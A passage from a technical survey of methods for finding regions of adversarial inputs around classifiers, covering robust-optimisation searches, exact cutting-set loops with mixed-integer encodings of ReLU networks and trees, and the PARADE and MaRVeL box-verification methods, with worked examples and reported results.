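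Hughes and colleagues compared the empty-sphere search with Bertsimas and colleagues' descent directions search, restarted from random points. Each run could use up to 10,000 evaluations, with at most 100 random samples around a centre. On the polynomial, three versions of the empty-sphere search reached average worst-case costs between 5.3 and 5.5, compared with 5.1 for restarted descent directions. The difference was not statistically significant, but the empty-sphere versions used only about 700 to 1,000 evaluations. In 100 dimensions, the version that places its spheres with a genetic algorithm gave the best result on all eight test functions. It did much worse than restarted descent on two smooth functions in seven and ten dimensions, where following the slope works well.

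The results in 100 dimensions should be treated with caution because random sampling is a weak inner search. On a linear function of 100 variables, the best of 100 random points in a ball typically achieves about a quarter of the largest possible increase. Hughes and colleagues re-evaluated their final solutions with a million points, but even the best of a million achieves less than half. Their comparison may still rank the methods correctly, but the true worst cases are probably higher than the reported ones. The stopping rule also becomes less useful as dimensions are added. From seven dimensions upwards, every run used its whole budget without showing that no empty sphere was left.

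In *Particle Swarm Metaheuristics for Robust Optimisation with Implementation Uncertainty*, Hughes, Goerigk and Dokka (2020) combine both searches with a swarm of moving candidates and beat the earlier methods in almost 80% of cases. *Derivative-free robust optimization by outer approximations* gives a method that samples the uncertainty set without using gradients, and proves that the method's output is Clarke stationary. This means the output satisfies a version of the zero-slope condition that also applies at kinks, but it may not be a global optimum.

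### From adversarial attacks back to process control

Machine-learning researchers took up this style of robust optimisation, and *ARRTOC* (Ahmed, del Rio-Chanona and Mercangöz, 2023) brings it back to engineering. The paper uses it to choose set-points, the target values that controllers try to maintain in a chemical plant. It treats noise and disturbances as adversarial perturbations and looks for set-points that remain profitable when the controllers miss them by a limited amount.

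ARRTOC adds constraints to the search. Whenever a neighbour violates a constraint, the next step moves away from the violating neighbours and ignores the objective. The search tries to reduce the worst-case objective only when it finds no violations. This suits problem A, because the tester can use ‖x − x₀‖₂ as the objective and require −m(x + s) ≤ 0 for every disturbance s. The worst-case distance over an L2 ball is the centre's distance plus ρ, so minimising the worst-case distance also minimises the centre's distance.

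It also allows a different radius for each variable, which turns the ball into an ellipsoid. Dividing each variable by its radius turns the ellipsoid back into a ball, so the descent theorem applies again.

Ahmed and colleagues tested the method on a simulated bioreactor, in which too high a flow washes out the microorganisms and stops production. The set-point with the highest predicted productivity, 9.0 kg of biomass per cubic metre, led to wash-out in all ten runs. With a radius of 1.0, ARRTOC chose 8.5, which never led to wash-out. Backing off by the full radius, to 8.0, was also safe but about 10% less productive. The search could stay closer to the optimum because productivity falls steeply on one side of it and gently on the other.

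In a simulated evaporator, the ordinary optimum lay where three constraints met, and the plant violated a constraint about 40% to almost 70% of the time, depending on the controller. At the robust set-points, it did so about 10% of the time on average. For the weakest controller, predicted profit fell from $89 to $58 per second, but realised profit rose from $23 to $50. Some violations remained because robustness only covers the chosen uncertainty set. Ahmed and colleagues had measured how far each variable strayed around a different set-point, so their radii may have been too small for the new ones.

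### How the inner search fails

When an inner search misses the worst neighbour, it overstates the region. The outer search compounds this error because it moves towards centres with good reported margins, some of which are good only because the inner search failed there. A miss can also send the search in the wrong direction. As Ahmed and colleagues point out, the direction is safe if every true worst displacement is a weighted sum of those found, with non-negative weights. Since d·s is negative for each displacement found, it is then negative for the true ones too. Without this condition, a step may raise the worst-case cost.

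The symptom is a reported margin that drops when the tester doubles K, adds random starts or switches to another attack. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice and length of attacks can matter in ordinary robustness tests. Under the L1 norm, their combination of minimum-norm attacks matched or beat AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on 8 of 13 defended models with 4,000 queries per input, and on all 13 with 12,000. Minimum-norm attacks are especially useful for region search because they can start from a candidate centre and search for the nearest input that the model does not label as t. Any distance they return is an upper limit on the region's radius.

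The search may also stop at a spurious robust minimum, a centre that looks surrounded by bad neighbours but isn't. This happens when σ is so large that the list includes harmless neighbours, which block every direction. Ahmed and colleagues start σ at a fifth of the gap between the worst cost found and the cost at the centre. When the cone program has no solution, they divide σ by 1.05 and try again, accepting the minimum only once σ falls below 0.001. A tester can check a suspected minimum by moving the centre slightly in random directions and repeating the inner search. If the worst-case margin improves, the minimum was spurious. Otherwise, the centre may still be only a local optimum, and restarting elsewhere may find a better one.

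ReLU networks break the smoothness condition in the theorem. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) describes how such a network is linear on each of an extremely large number of input regions. The gradient jumps at the borders between them. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this but do not expect it to matter in practice, because the borders take up no volume and training should never land exactly on one. Their argument is less reassuring when an optimiser is climbing towards a ridge. Suppose f(x) = x₂ − 3|x₁|, with the centre at (0, 0) and ρ = 1. The worst neighbour is (0, 1), on a ridge where the gradient jumps from (3, 1) to (−3, 1). The centre should move straight down, but a step against either gradient goes three times as far sideways as down. The centre then zigzags while its worst-case margin barely improves. Smaller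 steps help, and in this example so does using the displacement (0, 1) in place of the gradient.

The margin subtracts the highest rival score, so it has its own kinks wherever two rival classes tie for that score. A tester can avoid these kinks by running a separate inner search against each rival, which also adds neighbours to the list.

The inner search multiplies the computation in every outer step. An ordinary PGD attack with 100 steps computes 100 gradients. A region search with 20 inner steps from five starting points computes 101 gradients per outer step, or 10,100 over 100 outer steps. Starting each inner search from the previous worst neighbour saves some of this work, because that neighbour often remains bad after a small move. The early stopping used by Hughes and colleagues saves more when the tester only needs to know whether a new centre beats the current best. In their higher-dimensional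 tests, the empty-sphere search often visited thousands of centres, while the methods without early stopping could visit only 100. But early stopping can only reject a centre, so the tester should run the largest inner search on the final candidate.

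## Exact search by adding one violated constraint at a time

A gradient search can miss the worst disturbance or settle on a region that is not the nearest. Maragno and colleagues avoid both errors on small models by giving every step to a solver that proves its answers optimal. Their method solves problem A, which is to find, for a given radius ρ, the centre closest to x₀ whose whole ρ-ball gets the wanted label. They designed it for counterfactual explanations, such as the smallest change that would have turned a refused loan into an approved one.

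### Explanations and attacks

*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ, even though the same minimum-distance problem produces both. The model must misclassify an adversarial example, but it may well classify a counterfactual correctly. For example, if a bank's model would approve an applicant who earned €5,000 more a year and had one loan fewer, she has an explanation she can act on. If it would also approve her for claiming two more pets than she has, that false claim is an attack. A model that never made mistakes would have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, such as an image of a 9 that looks like a given 3.

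Freiesleben also argues that closeness to the original input matters more for counterfactual explanations than for adversarial examples. If a counterfactual isn't the nearest input with the new label, it may list changes that had no influence on the decision, whereas an adversarial example still works from slightly farther away. Moving past the boundary to gain a region therefore does little harm to an attack, but it weakens an explanation, because the applicant learns a range of sufficient salaries instead of the lowest one. The two fields still use similar methods. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods from each are equivalent, and bounds the distance between their solutions when they are not.

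The method guarantees only the label that the model assigns. As ρ grows, the nearest valid centre moves away from x₀, and t may eventually become the true label. Adding the budget ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε prevents this if ε is small enough to preserve the true label throughout the region.

### The master problem and the adversarial problem

For a linear model, the dual norm reduces the infinitely many conditions of problem A to one. The general form of this reduction requires strong duality, which most problems built on networks or trees lack. Maragno and colleagues instead keep a finite list of disturbances, starting with only s = 0, and repeat three steps.

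1. Master problem: find the x closest to x₀ for which m(x + s) ≥ 0 for every s on the list.
2. Adversarial problem: keep that x and find the disturbance in the ball with the lowest margin m(x + s).
3. If this margin is at least −v, where v is a small tolerance, stop. Otherwise add the disturbance to the list and return to step 1.

The first master problem is the ordinary minimum-distance problem, so the loop begins at the nearest adversarial point. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the model misclassifies everything beyond the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10 and everything inside a disc of radius 0.3 around (−1.5, 0). If the margin near the disc falls steadily with distance from its centre, the loop runs as follows under L2 with ρ = 0.5.

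| Round | Centre from the master problem | Distance from x₀ | Disturbance added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1.2, 0) | 1.2 | (0.5, 0) |
| 2 | (−1.7, 0) | 1.7 | (−0.5, 0) |
| 3 | (1.38, 1.84) | 2.3 | (−0.3, −0.4) |
| 4 | (1.5, 2.0) | 2.5 | none |

The disc is 0.6 wide, so it has room for a centre and one neighbour 0.5 away, but not for neighbours on both sides. After round 2 the master problem has no solution left in the disc, so its next solution is on the other side of x₀. A gradient search that started in the disc would probably have stayed there.

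### Why the distances are lower bounds and the loop ends

The general method is older than its use on classifiers. Mutapcic and Boyd (2009), in *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, explain why each master problem gives a lower bound. The master problem enforces only some of the conditions, so any centre that is valid for the whole ball is also valid for the master problem, and its smallest distance can't exceed the true one. Round 3 of the example therefore proves that no region with ρ = 0.5 has its centre closer than 2.3. When a centre passes the adversarial check, it satisfies every condition and no valid centre is closer, so it is optimal. If the master problem has no solution, no region of that radius exists.

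A tester who stops early can therefore still report that no region of radius ρ lies within a certain distance of x₀. If the solver has not finished the last master problem, the tester should report the solver's lower bound for that problem, because the best centre found so far may be farther from x₀ than the optimal one.

The loop ends because successive centres cannot crowd together. Let K again be a bound on how fast the margin can change per unit of distance. Suppose the adversarial problem finds a disturbance s with m(x + s) < −v. Every later centre x′ must satisfy m(x′ + s) ≥ 0, so the margin changes by more than v between x + s and x′ + s, and x′ must be more than v/K away from x. Only a finite number of points can keep that distance from one another in a bounded space. If the space has n dimensions and fits in a ball of radius R, the number of rounds is at most

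(RK/v + 1)ⁿ.

In the example, with R = 3, K = 5 and v = 0.01, the bound is about 2.3 million rounds, but the loop needed four. For a 784-pixel image, the bound is too large to be useful. Mutapcic and Boyd note that real runs need far fewer rounds, typically around ten in their convex problems. Their proof doesn't require convexity, though convexity makes the master problem easier to solve.

When the loop stops, the margin is at least −v throughout the ball, so a few disturbances might still restore the right label. A tester can rule this out by requiring a margin of 2v instead of zero in the master problem and stopping once the lowest margin is at least v.

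The guarantee depends on solving the adversarial problem exactly. An approximate search can miss the worst disturbance and, as Mutapcic and Boyd warn, end the loop too soon. They suggest searching hardest at the final check. Their proof requires only that each added disturbance violate the condition by more than v, even if it is not the worst one. A tester can therefore run PGD in most rounds and call the exact solver only when PGD finds no such disturbance.

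### Encoding a ReLU network

To solve both problems exactly, the solver needs the model as a mixed-integer program. The on/off variable z that Fischetti and Jo attach to each ReLU provides this once the solver has bounds on the unit's weighted sum. If the sum u always lies between L < 0 and U > 0, the constraints on the output a are

a ≥ u, a ≥ 0, a ≤ u − L·z, a ≤ U·(1 − z), with z equal to 0 or 1.

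As before, z = 1 means that the unit outputs zero. *DCEmbed* (2026) gives the same encoding with the opposite convention for z. This encoding is usually called the big-M formulation, after the large constants that often stand in for L and U, and *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as still the most popular approach. The master and adversarial problems both feed x + s into this network, but the master problem solves for x with s known, while the adversarial problem solves for s with x known.

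Loose bounds slow the solver. To decide which on/off patterns it can discard, the solver first lets z take fractional values. With L = −2 and U = 3, a unit whose sum is 0 can then output up to 1.2, although its true output is 0. With bounds of −100 and 100, it can output up to 50. Maragno and colleagues use the constant 100 for all their networks. A constant that is too small would be worse, because it would exclude valid inputs, and the adversarial problem might then miss a disturbance.

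Fischetti and Jo compute better bounds layer by layer. For each unit, they remove all the other units in the same and later layers, then use the solver to find the smallest and largest values of that unit's sum. Without these bounds, their success rate on the 70-unit network fell from 67% to 7%. On a 46-unit network, the bounds cut the average time from 158 seconds to 12. Tight formulations and better use of bounds also made the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues two to three orders of magnitude faster than the previous best at finding the smallest adversarial change. In region search, the master problem contains many copies of the same network, so a tester can compute the bounds once, for an input range widened by ρ, and use them in every copy.

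Maragno and colleagues use a single score for yes/no decisions. With more classes, the master problem must keep the score of class t above that of every other class at each listed disturbance. The step that looks for violated constraints then solves one adversarial problem for each other class, and these problems can be solved in parallel.

### Trees, and a loop that never ends

A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input until it reaches a leaf. Each leaf has a score, usually the share of its training examples that belong to the wanted class, and the input passes if its leaf's score is at least a threshold τ. In the master problem, Maragno and colleagues give each leaf an on/off variable for every listed disturbance. For each disturbance, they require exactly one leaf's variable to be on and the disturbed input to satisfy that leaf's conditions. For forests and boosted trees,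 they repeat this for every tree and average the scores.

A tree's score jumps at the edge of a leaf, so no finite K exists and the convergence proof fails. The paper shows the consequence with a model whose score is 1 when x₂ ≤ ½ and 0 otherwise. The model rejects the clean input (0, 2), and the region is an L∞ box with ρ = 1. The nearest valid centre is (0, −½), where the top of the box touches the boundary.

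All rejected points have the same score, so any disturbance that leads to rejection counts as the worst, and the solver may return any of them. Suppose the loop starts from (0, 0) and the solver returns (1, ¾). The next master problem moves the centre down only as far as this disturbance requires, to (0, −¼). The solver then returns (1, 13/16), which is over the boundary by 1/16, and the centre moves to (0, −5/16), then to (0, −21/64). Each move is a quarter of the one before, so the centres approach (0, −⅓) and never reach (0, −½). The limit isn't valid either, because the disturbance (0, 1) takes it to x₂ = ⅔.

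To fix this, the authors replace the step with a slope. Their new score equals τ in every accepting leaf. In a rejecting leaf, it equals τ minus the smallest slack, where slack is the amount by which the input satisfies one of the leaf's conditions. The score falls as the input moves deeper into a rejecting leaf, so the worst disturbance is the one that moves it deepest. In the example, the solver must return a disturbance with s₂ = 1, and the next centre is (0, −½). The new score gives the same decisions as the tree except on the edges of leaves, where it may accept an input that the tree rejects. ReLU networks don't need this change because their scores are continuous.

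For a single tree, the tester can also take a shortcut by requiring the whole region to fit inside one accepting leaf. When each question concerns one feature and the region is an L∞ box, the tester moves every side of the leaf inwards by ρ and takes the point nearest to x₀ in what remains. It repeats this for each accepting leaf and keeps the best result, without needing a list of disturbances or on/off variables.

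The shortcut can return a region farther away than the exact method does, because it must fit the whole region inside one accepting leaf, while the exact method can use several. Suppose a tree with one feature accepts values from 0.50 to 0.54 in one leaf and from 0.54 to 0.90 in the next. From x₀ = 0.40 with ρ = 0.05, the exact method puts the centre at 0.55, a distance of 0.15. The first leaf is too narrow for the whole region, so the shortcut must use the second and puts the centre at 0.59, a distance of 0.19. On ten cases from a diabetes dataset, Maragno and colleagues found that the shortcut was faster and that its running time didn't depend on ρ, but its extra distance grew with ρ. If every accepting leaf is too narrow, the shortcut finds no region, even if one exists across several leaves.

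### How the method performed

Maragno and colleagues tested the full loop on three public datasets: Banknote Authentication, Diabetes, and Ionosphere, which contains radar measurements. They scaled every feature to between 0 and 1, drew 20 inputs from each dataset, measured distance in L1 and limited each run to 1,000 seconds on a laptop-class processor. The table gives some of their results for L∞ boxes with ρ = 0.05. Each cell shows the average time in seconds, the average number of iterations and, if any of the 20 runs timed out, how many did.

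| Model | Banknote (4 features) | Diabetes (8 features) | Ionosphere (34 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree, depth 10 | 2.2 s, 3.0 | 8.8 s, 4.5 | 3.7 s, 3.0 |
| Random forest, 100 trees | 156 s, 8.7 | 454 s, 15.4, 13 timed out | 156 s, 5.8, 16 timed out |
| Boosted trees, 100 trees | 274 s, 17.3, 4 timed out | all 20 timed out | 537 s, 15.0, 17 timed out |
| Network, one layer of 10 | 0.9 s, 1.0 | 1.0 s, 1.2 | 3.0 s, 3.0 |
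| Network, three layers of 10 | 1.5 s, 1.0 | 2.0 s, 1.7 | 230 s, 4.9, 10 timed out |
| Network, one layer of 100 | 1.8 s, 1.0 | 5.9 s, 1.8 | 290 s, 2.7, 10 timed out |

The averages evidently cover only the runs that finished, because including the 16 forest runs on Ionosphere that reached the time limit would raise the forest average there to at least 800 seconds. An iteration count of 1.0 probably means one added disturbance, since the nearest adversarial point lies on the boundary and should fail the first check.

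The paper attributes the long running times mainly to the complexity of the model, and secondarily to the number of features. The tree results fit this explanation. The boosted model that timed out on every Diabetes input was also badly overfitted, with 99% accuracy on its training data and 62% on test data. At ρ = 0.01, only one of its 20 runs timed out. The network results fit less well, because the search on the layer of 100 units took two seconds with 4 features but timed out on half the inputs with 34.

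L2 balls were generally harder. For a layer of 50 units on Ionosphere, 15 of 20 runs timed out at ρ = 0.01, but only 2 at ρ = 0.05. Smaller radii were generally easier in the paper's experiments, and the authors don't explain this exception.

A run that times out still leaves a series of centres, each with a known distance and a measurable radius. For the boosted trees on Diabetes, the best radius averaged 0.022, a little under half the target. For the layer of 100 units on Ionosphere, it averaged 0.000 to three decimals, so those runs found practically no region. The distance rises from one round to the next, but the radius goes up and down, because the master problem always returns the nearest centre that the current list allows. The tester should therefore keep the centre with the largest radius, which may not be the last.

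Maragno and colleagues compared their exact method with the gradient-based method of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues on four small networks, using L2 balls and ten inputs per network. At ρ = 0.1, the gradient method achieved the full radius for 50% to 80% of the inputs on each network. At ρ = 0.2, it did so for no inputs on two networks and for 30% and 40% of the inputs on the other two. The exact method achieved the full radius for every input except two Diabetes inputs at ρ = 0.2, where it ran out of time with smaller regions. Any radius below ρ counts as a failure, so these percentages don't show how far the gradient method fell short. One of the gradient method's ten solutions for the 10-unit Ionosphere network failed to flip the decision even at the centre.

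### The growing master problem

Each new disturbance adds another copy of the model to the master problem, because the solver must compute the model's output at x + s separately for each s. A network with N ReLUs and k added disturbances needs up to N(k + 1) on/off variables. The adversarial problem always has just one copy, and its input stays within the small ρ-ball, so many units are on or off throughout the ball and need no variable. When Maragno and colleagues timed both problems for 100 boosted trees, the adversarial problem stayed fast, while the time for the master problem grew exponentially with the number of rounds.

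This rules out most image classifiers. Fischetti and Jo reported in 2017 that finding a single adversarial point for a digit classifier with 186 hidden units took an hour or more. Adding ten disturbances would increase the number of switches from 186 to 2,046. A small budget helps a great deal, because restricting the centre to the ε-ball tightens the bounds in every copy. Maragno and colleagues instead search the whole range of each feature.

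A known region can also speed up the master problem. If a gradient search finds a candidate region and solving the adversarial problem confirms it, the region's centre satisfies every master problem the loop can produce. The solver can start from that centre and discard any solution farther from the original input. Fischetti and Jo proposed a similar combination for point attacks, in which gradient descent supplies a first solution for the solver to improve.

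Other work makes each copy smaller. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* lists exact transformations that turn a network into an equivalent one with fewer on/off variables or tighter constants, which would help in every copy the loop uses. For tree ensembles, *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) replaces the mixed-integer program with constraint programming, which works by ruling out values for each variable. Moving a feature between two neighbouring thresholds doesn't change the ensemble's output, so the solver only has to choose an interval. This gave the best overall performance among exact methods across ten datasets. However, the method searches only for single points. In a master problem, each listed disturbance shifts the thresholds by a different amount and cuts the intervals into smaller pieces, so some of the advantage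 would probably disappear as the list grows.

In *Structure-Aware Robust Counterfactual Explanations via Conditional Gaussian Network Classifiers*, Liao, Yoo and colleagues (2026) apply the loop to a classifier that models how features depend on one another, using the same three datasets. They measure disturbances relative to the correlations in the data, so the region stretches in directions in which features normally vary together. The margin is now quadratic, and they try two ways of handling it. One solves the quadratic problems directly. The other replaces each product of two variables with linear bounds and halves the search range around the latest centre in every round. This loses the convergence guarantee, and the master problem no longer gives a lower bound because the nearest valid centre may lie outside the reduced range. The direct version was especially stable and efficient,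 so the approximation had little benefit on these small problems.

Much of the related work in the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) protects explanations against model retraining. A region in input space does not by itself provide this protection.

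## Shrinking a box until every point in it is proved adversarial

The exact loop is too slow for most image classifiers. PARADE (from "provably robust adversarial examples"), a method by Dimitrov and colleagues, tackles problem C, the search for a large region within the budget, without trying to find the best possible one. It starts with a box that is too big and trims it until a verifier can prove that every point inside is adversarial, meaning that the model classifies it as t.

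### How a verifier bounds the margin

PARADE needs a verifier that returns linear lower bounds, not only a yes or no. For each rival class y, the bound is a linear function of the pixels, B(x), that never exceeds the score of t minus the score of y anywhere in the box. B(x) is easy to minimise over the box, because each pixel is set to its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and to its upper limit if it is negative. If the minimum is positive for every rival class, the whole box is adversarial.

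Dimitrov and colleagues mainly use a verifier called DeepPoly. The weighted sums in a network are already linear, so DeepPoly only has to approximate the ReLUs. When a unit's weighted sum u lies between L < 0 and U > 0, DeepPoly traps the unit's output a between two straight lines. The upper line joins the ends of the ReLU's graph:

a ≤ U(u − L)/(U − L).

The lower line is either a ≥ 0 or a ≥ u, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines. If the unit is on or off throughout the box, DeepPoly uses its exact output instead.

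DeepPoly then works backwards from the margin, layer by layer. It replaces each unit with its lower line if the unit raises the margin, and with its upper line if the unit reduces the margin, until only pixels remain. The limits L and U come from the same calculation, which DeepPoly runs for each unit in turn, starting with the first layer.

The resulting bound is safe, but it can be too low to be useful. Take a network with a single pixel x between 0 and 1 and the margin

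m(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) − x + 0.75.

The margin falls from 0.75 at x = 0 to 0.25 at x = ½, then rises back to 0.75 at x = 1, so the whole interval is adversarial. The ReLU's input runs from −1 to 1, so the two lower lines are equally good by DeepPoly's rule. Using a ≥ 0 gives the bound B(x) = 0.75 − x, which is −0.25 at x = 1, and using a ≥ 2x − 1 gives B(x) = x − 0.25, which is −0.25 at x = 0. Both bounds go below zero, so the verifier rejects the box even though every point in it is adversarial.

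Each line is exact on one half of the interval and poor on the other. The ReLU is off throughout one half and on throughout the other, so if the tester checks [0, ½] and [½, 1] separately, both pass with a minimum of 0.25. For this reason, smaller boxes generally give tighter bounds, and PARADE depends on this.

### Trimming the box

PARADE holds the verifier's latest bound fixed while it trims the box, so it runs the verifier only once per round. Dimitrov and colleagues decided against adjusting the sides of the box by gradient steps on the bound because each step would need a full run of the verifier, a small change to the box can change the bound greatly, and a badly placed starting box led to small regions.

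1. Attack the clean input many times and fit a box around the adversarial points. For pixel changes, the authors collected 2,500 points with PGD and 2,500 with Frank-Wolfe, another gradient-based method.
2. Run the verifier on the box. Take the bound B(x) with the lowest minimum, and call that minimum e.
3. If e is at least zero, return the box.
4. Otherwise, trim the box until B(x) ≥ c·e everywhere in it, where c is a number between 0 and 1, while keeping the total width of all sides as large as possible.
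5. Go back to step 2, or give up after a fixed number of rounds.

Step 4 is a linear program whose unknowns are the new limits of each pixel. For example, let the box be [0, 1] × [0, 1], with B(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ − 1 and c = 0.65. The minimum is e = −1, at the corner (0, 0). If l₁ and l₂ are the new lower limits, the condition becomes 2l₁ + l₂ − 1 ≥ −0.65, or

2l₁ + l₂ ≥ 0.35.

Raising l₁ improves the bound twice as fast as raising l₂, for the same loss of width. The program therefore raises only l₁, to 0.175, and leaves the other three sides in place. Uniform shrinking, which moves every side inwards by the same amount, would have to move each by 0.117 to meet the same condition. It would leave an area of 0.59 instead of 0.825, partly because it also lowers the upper limits, which does not improve the bound.

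With thousands of pixels, the program trims the pixel with the largest coefficient first and moves on to the next only when that pixel has no width left. PARADE can therefore leave some pixels fixed, which reduces the region's guaranteed radius to zero. Maximising the shortest side instead would raise both lower limits in the example to 0.117, making the shortest side 0.883 instead of 0.825.

### How hard to trim

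Setting c = 0 would end the search after one trim, because B(x) ≥ 0 throughout the new box, [0.5, 1] × [0, 1] in the example, would already prove it adversarial. But the verifier calculated B(x) for the original, larger box, and recalculating it for a smaller box may give a tighter bound. If the new bound after the gentler trim is 2x₁ + x₂ − 0.3, its minimum over the box is 0.05, and PARADE returns a box with 65% more area than the one from c = 0. If the bound hasn't improved, PARADE trims again. Once c·e is very close to zero, it switches to requiring B(x) ≥ 0, which prevents an endless series of tiny trims.

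Dimitrov and colleagues measured the effect of c on an MNIST network that they attacked by scaling and shifting the digits. They tried to find regions for 46 combinations of image and target class.

| c | Regions found | Average rounds | Average time | Median size, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 25 | 1.6 | 264 s | 10⁵⁹ images |
| 0.55 | 36 | 2.9 | 333 s | 10⁵² images |
| 0.65 | 42 | 4.5 | 441 s | 10⁶⁴ images |
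| 0.75 | 44 | 6.7 | 585 s | 10⁶⁷ images |
| 0.85 | 44 | 10.6 | 871 s | 10¹¹³ images |

Hard trimming loses regions as well as volume, because a region only counts if it holds more than 1,000 images. Going from 0.75 to 0.85 took 50% longer and produced no additional regions, but the regions were far larger.

Each round reduces the shortfall to at most c times its previous value if shrinking the box never worsens the bound over the points that remain. DeepPoly doesn't guarantee this, because it may switch a unit's lower line as the box shrinks, and the new line can give a looser bound on the margin. The PARADE paper reports that the condition usually holds in practice. When it doesn't, PARADE may need more rounds or find nothing, but it still returns a box only after the verifier has proved that every point in it is adversarial.

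For pixel changes, c starts at 0.99 and is multiplied by 0.99 in every round, so the first rounds trim the box very little. If the condition holds, the shortfall drops by about half in 12 rounds and by 99% in 30.

### Results for pixel changes

The main experiment used five networks and the first 100 test images of MNIST or CIFAR-10, excluding those the network misclassified. Each L∞ budget was chosen so that attacks would sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. This gave 194 combinations of image and target class. PARADE found a region for 193 of them, compared with 141 for uniform shrinking.

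| Network | Budget ε | Combinations | Uniform shrinking: found, median size | PARADE: found, median size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 8 layers of 200 units | 0.045 | 53 | 41, 10²⁴ | 53, 10¹²¹ |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.12 | 32 | 31, 10³³⁹ | 32, 10⁴⁹⁴ |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 0.05 | 29 | 15, 10⁹ | 28, 10¹³⁷ |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 0.006 | 44 | 28, 10³⁶⁰ | 44, 10⁴⁸⁶ |
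| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 0.008 | 36 | 26, 10³⁸⁰ | 36, 10⁵⁷³ |

In the one case where PARADE failed, the starting box itself held fewer than 1,000 images. The largest median, 10⁵⁷³ images, is equivalent to about 1.5 options for each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. Finding a region on that network took about two minutes with a 16-core processor. On the MNIST networks, uniform shrinking took between three minutes and half an hour.

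PARADE's search did not converge on two of the MNIST networks, the eight-layer one and the large convolutional one, where DeepPoly's bound on the starting box was below −1,000. The researchers first shrank the box uniformly until the bound rose above −100, then ran PARADE. They suspect that approximation errors build up in deep and wide networks. A starting box can thus be too large for the verifier's bound to be useful in deciding where to trim.

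A 2019 method by Liu, Tomioka and Cevher is a tougher comparison. It also gives each pixel its own range, but finds the ranges by following gradients through the verifier's linear bounds. Dimitrov and colleagues adapted it to adversarial regions and started both methods from the same boxes on another MNIST network, which has eight layers of 200 units. In about 200 seconds per region, PARADE succeeded on all 84 attempts and the older method on 76. The methods differed much more in the size of their regions, with a median of 10¹⁸⁴ images for PARADE and 10⁴⁶ for the older method.

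### Rotations, scaling and other transformations

PARADE can also search for a range of transformations, such as all rotations between 5 and 8 degrees combined with all enlargements between 2% and 6%. The box then has three or four dimensions, one for each parameter, instead of hundreds or thousands. Another verifier, DeepG, computes linear bounds on the pixel values the transformations can produce and passes them to DeepPoly.

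Total width is a poor objective because maximising it can shrink one parameter's range to nothing. PARADE therefore maximises the logarithm of the volume, which favours sides of roughly equal size. This makes the problem nonlinear, so PARADE uses gradient steps from many random starts. The starting box comes from 15,000 randomly transformed images, or 50,000 when there are four parameters.

To tighten the bounds, PARADE first splits the starting box in two and trims each piece separately, much as halving the interval fixed the one-pixel example. Because the pieces shrink independently, a gap can open between them, so the two resulting adversarial boxes may not form one connected region.

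Across nine experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, PARADE found regions for 356 of 392 combinations. The baseline, which divided the starting box into more pieces but did no trimming, found regions for 33 and took a similar time or longer. PARADE took about 6 to 25 minutes per region on average. On the small CIFAR-10 network, with rotations of up to 2.5 degrees, scaling of up to 10% and slight shearing, it found regions in all 29 cases, and the median region held more than 10⁵⁹⁹ images.

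Most of those images are not rotated or rescaled versions of the original, but the count includes them because DeepG's limits are loose. All the images are adversarial, but for someone interested in rotations, the range of angles is more informative than the number of images.

### Cutting corners off the starting box

After finding a box for pixel changes, PARADE can try to extend it to a polyhedron. In the two-pixel example, the bound 2x₁ + x₂ − 1 proves that every point above the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 1 is adversarial. These points make up 75% of the square, while the largest box above the line covers only 50%.

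PARADE returns to the starting box and cuts it with tilted planes taken from the verifier's bounds. If a plane would cut into the box already proved adversarial, PARADE shifts the plane outwards until it no longer does. It then verifies what is left, and repeats the cutting and verification until the whole remaining polyhedron is proved adversarial.

Planes from the margin alone soon stopped helping because successive runs of the verifier produced nearly the same ones. Dimitrov and colleagues therefore add planes for every unit that is neither always on nor always off, chosen to push the unit towards one of those states. This makes the verifier more precise but takes a lot of computation, since finding the range of each such unit over a polyhedron requires solving two linear programs. The method also doesn't work with DeepG, whose approximations of the pixel values add errors. The polyhedral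 step succeeded for the same 193 combinations as the box search. How much it gained is unclear because the paper gives only upper limits on the sizes of the polyhedra.

### Growing a region from a point

A search can also start with a small box and expand it. *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization*, by Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, does this for correctly classified inputs. Its system, MaRVeL, looks for the largest box around an input in which the model classifies every point correctly.

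In each round, a mixed-integer verifier based on that of Tjeng and colleagues finds the weakest points in the current box, where the right label has the smallest lead over another label. MaRVeL computes gradients at those points and moves the sides of the box in a direction that balances enlarging the box against increasing the lead. If the verifier finds a misclassified point, MaRVeL returns to the last box that passed and freezes the sides that had moved outwards to include that point. It stops when every side is frozen or the box has almost stopped growing.

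This procedure does not require the label to be correct. A tester could start it from an adversarial point with a comfortable margin, use t as the label to preserve, and freeze each side of the box when it reaches the limit of the budget. The nearest adversarial point would be a poor starting point because it lies on the decision boundary, which leaves the box no room to grow on one side.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen also show that loose linear bounds can make the proved boxes much smaller. They compared MaRVeL with the method of Liu, Tomioka and Cevher and a later extension of it, both of which rely on CROWN, a verifier similar to DeepPoly. On seven fully connected networks, MaRVeL's boxes had sides about five times as long on average. On a toy network with two inputs, where they could calculate the best possible box, MaRVeL's average side reached 93% of the optimum, compared with at most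 26% for the older methods. Much of the difference comes from the verifier, since even for plain squares, the largest that CROWN could prove on the toy network had sides half as long as the largest the mixed-integer verifier could prove.

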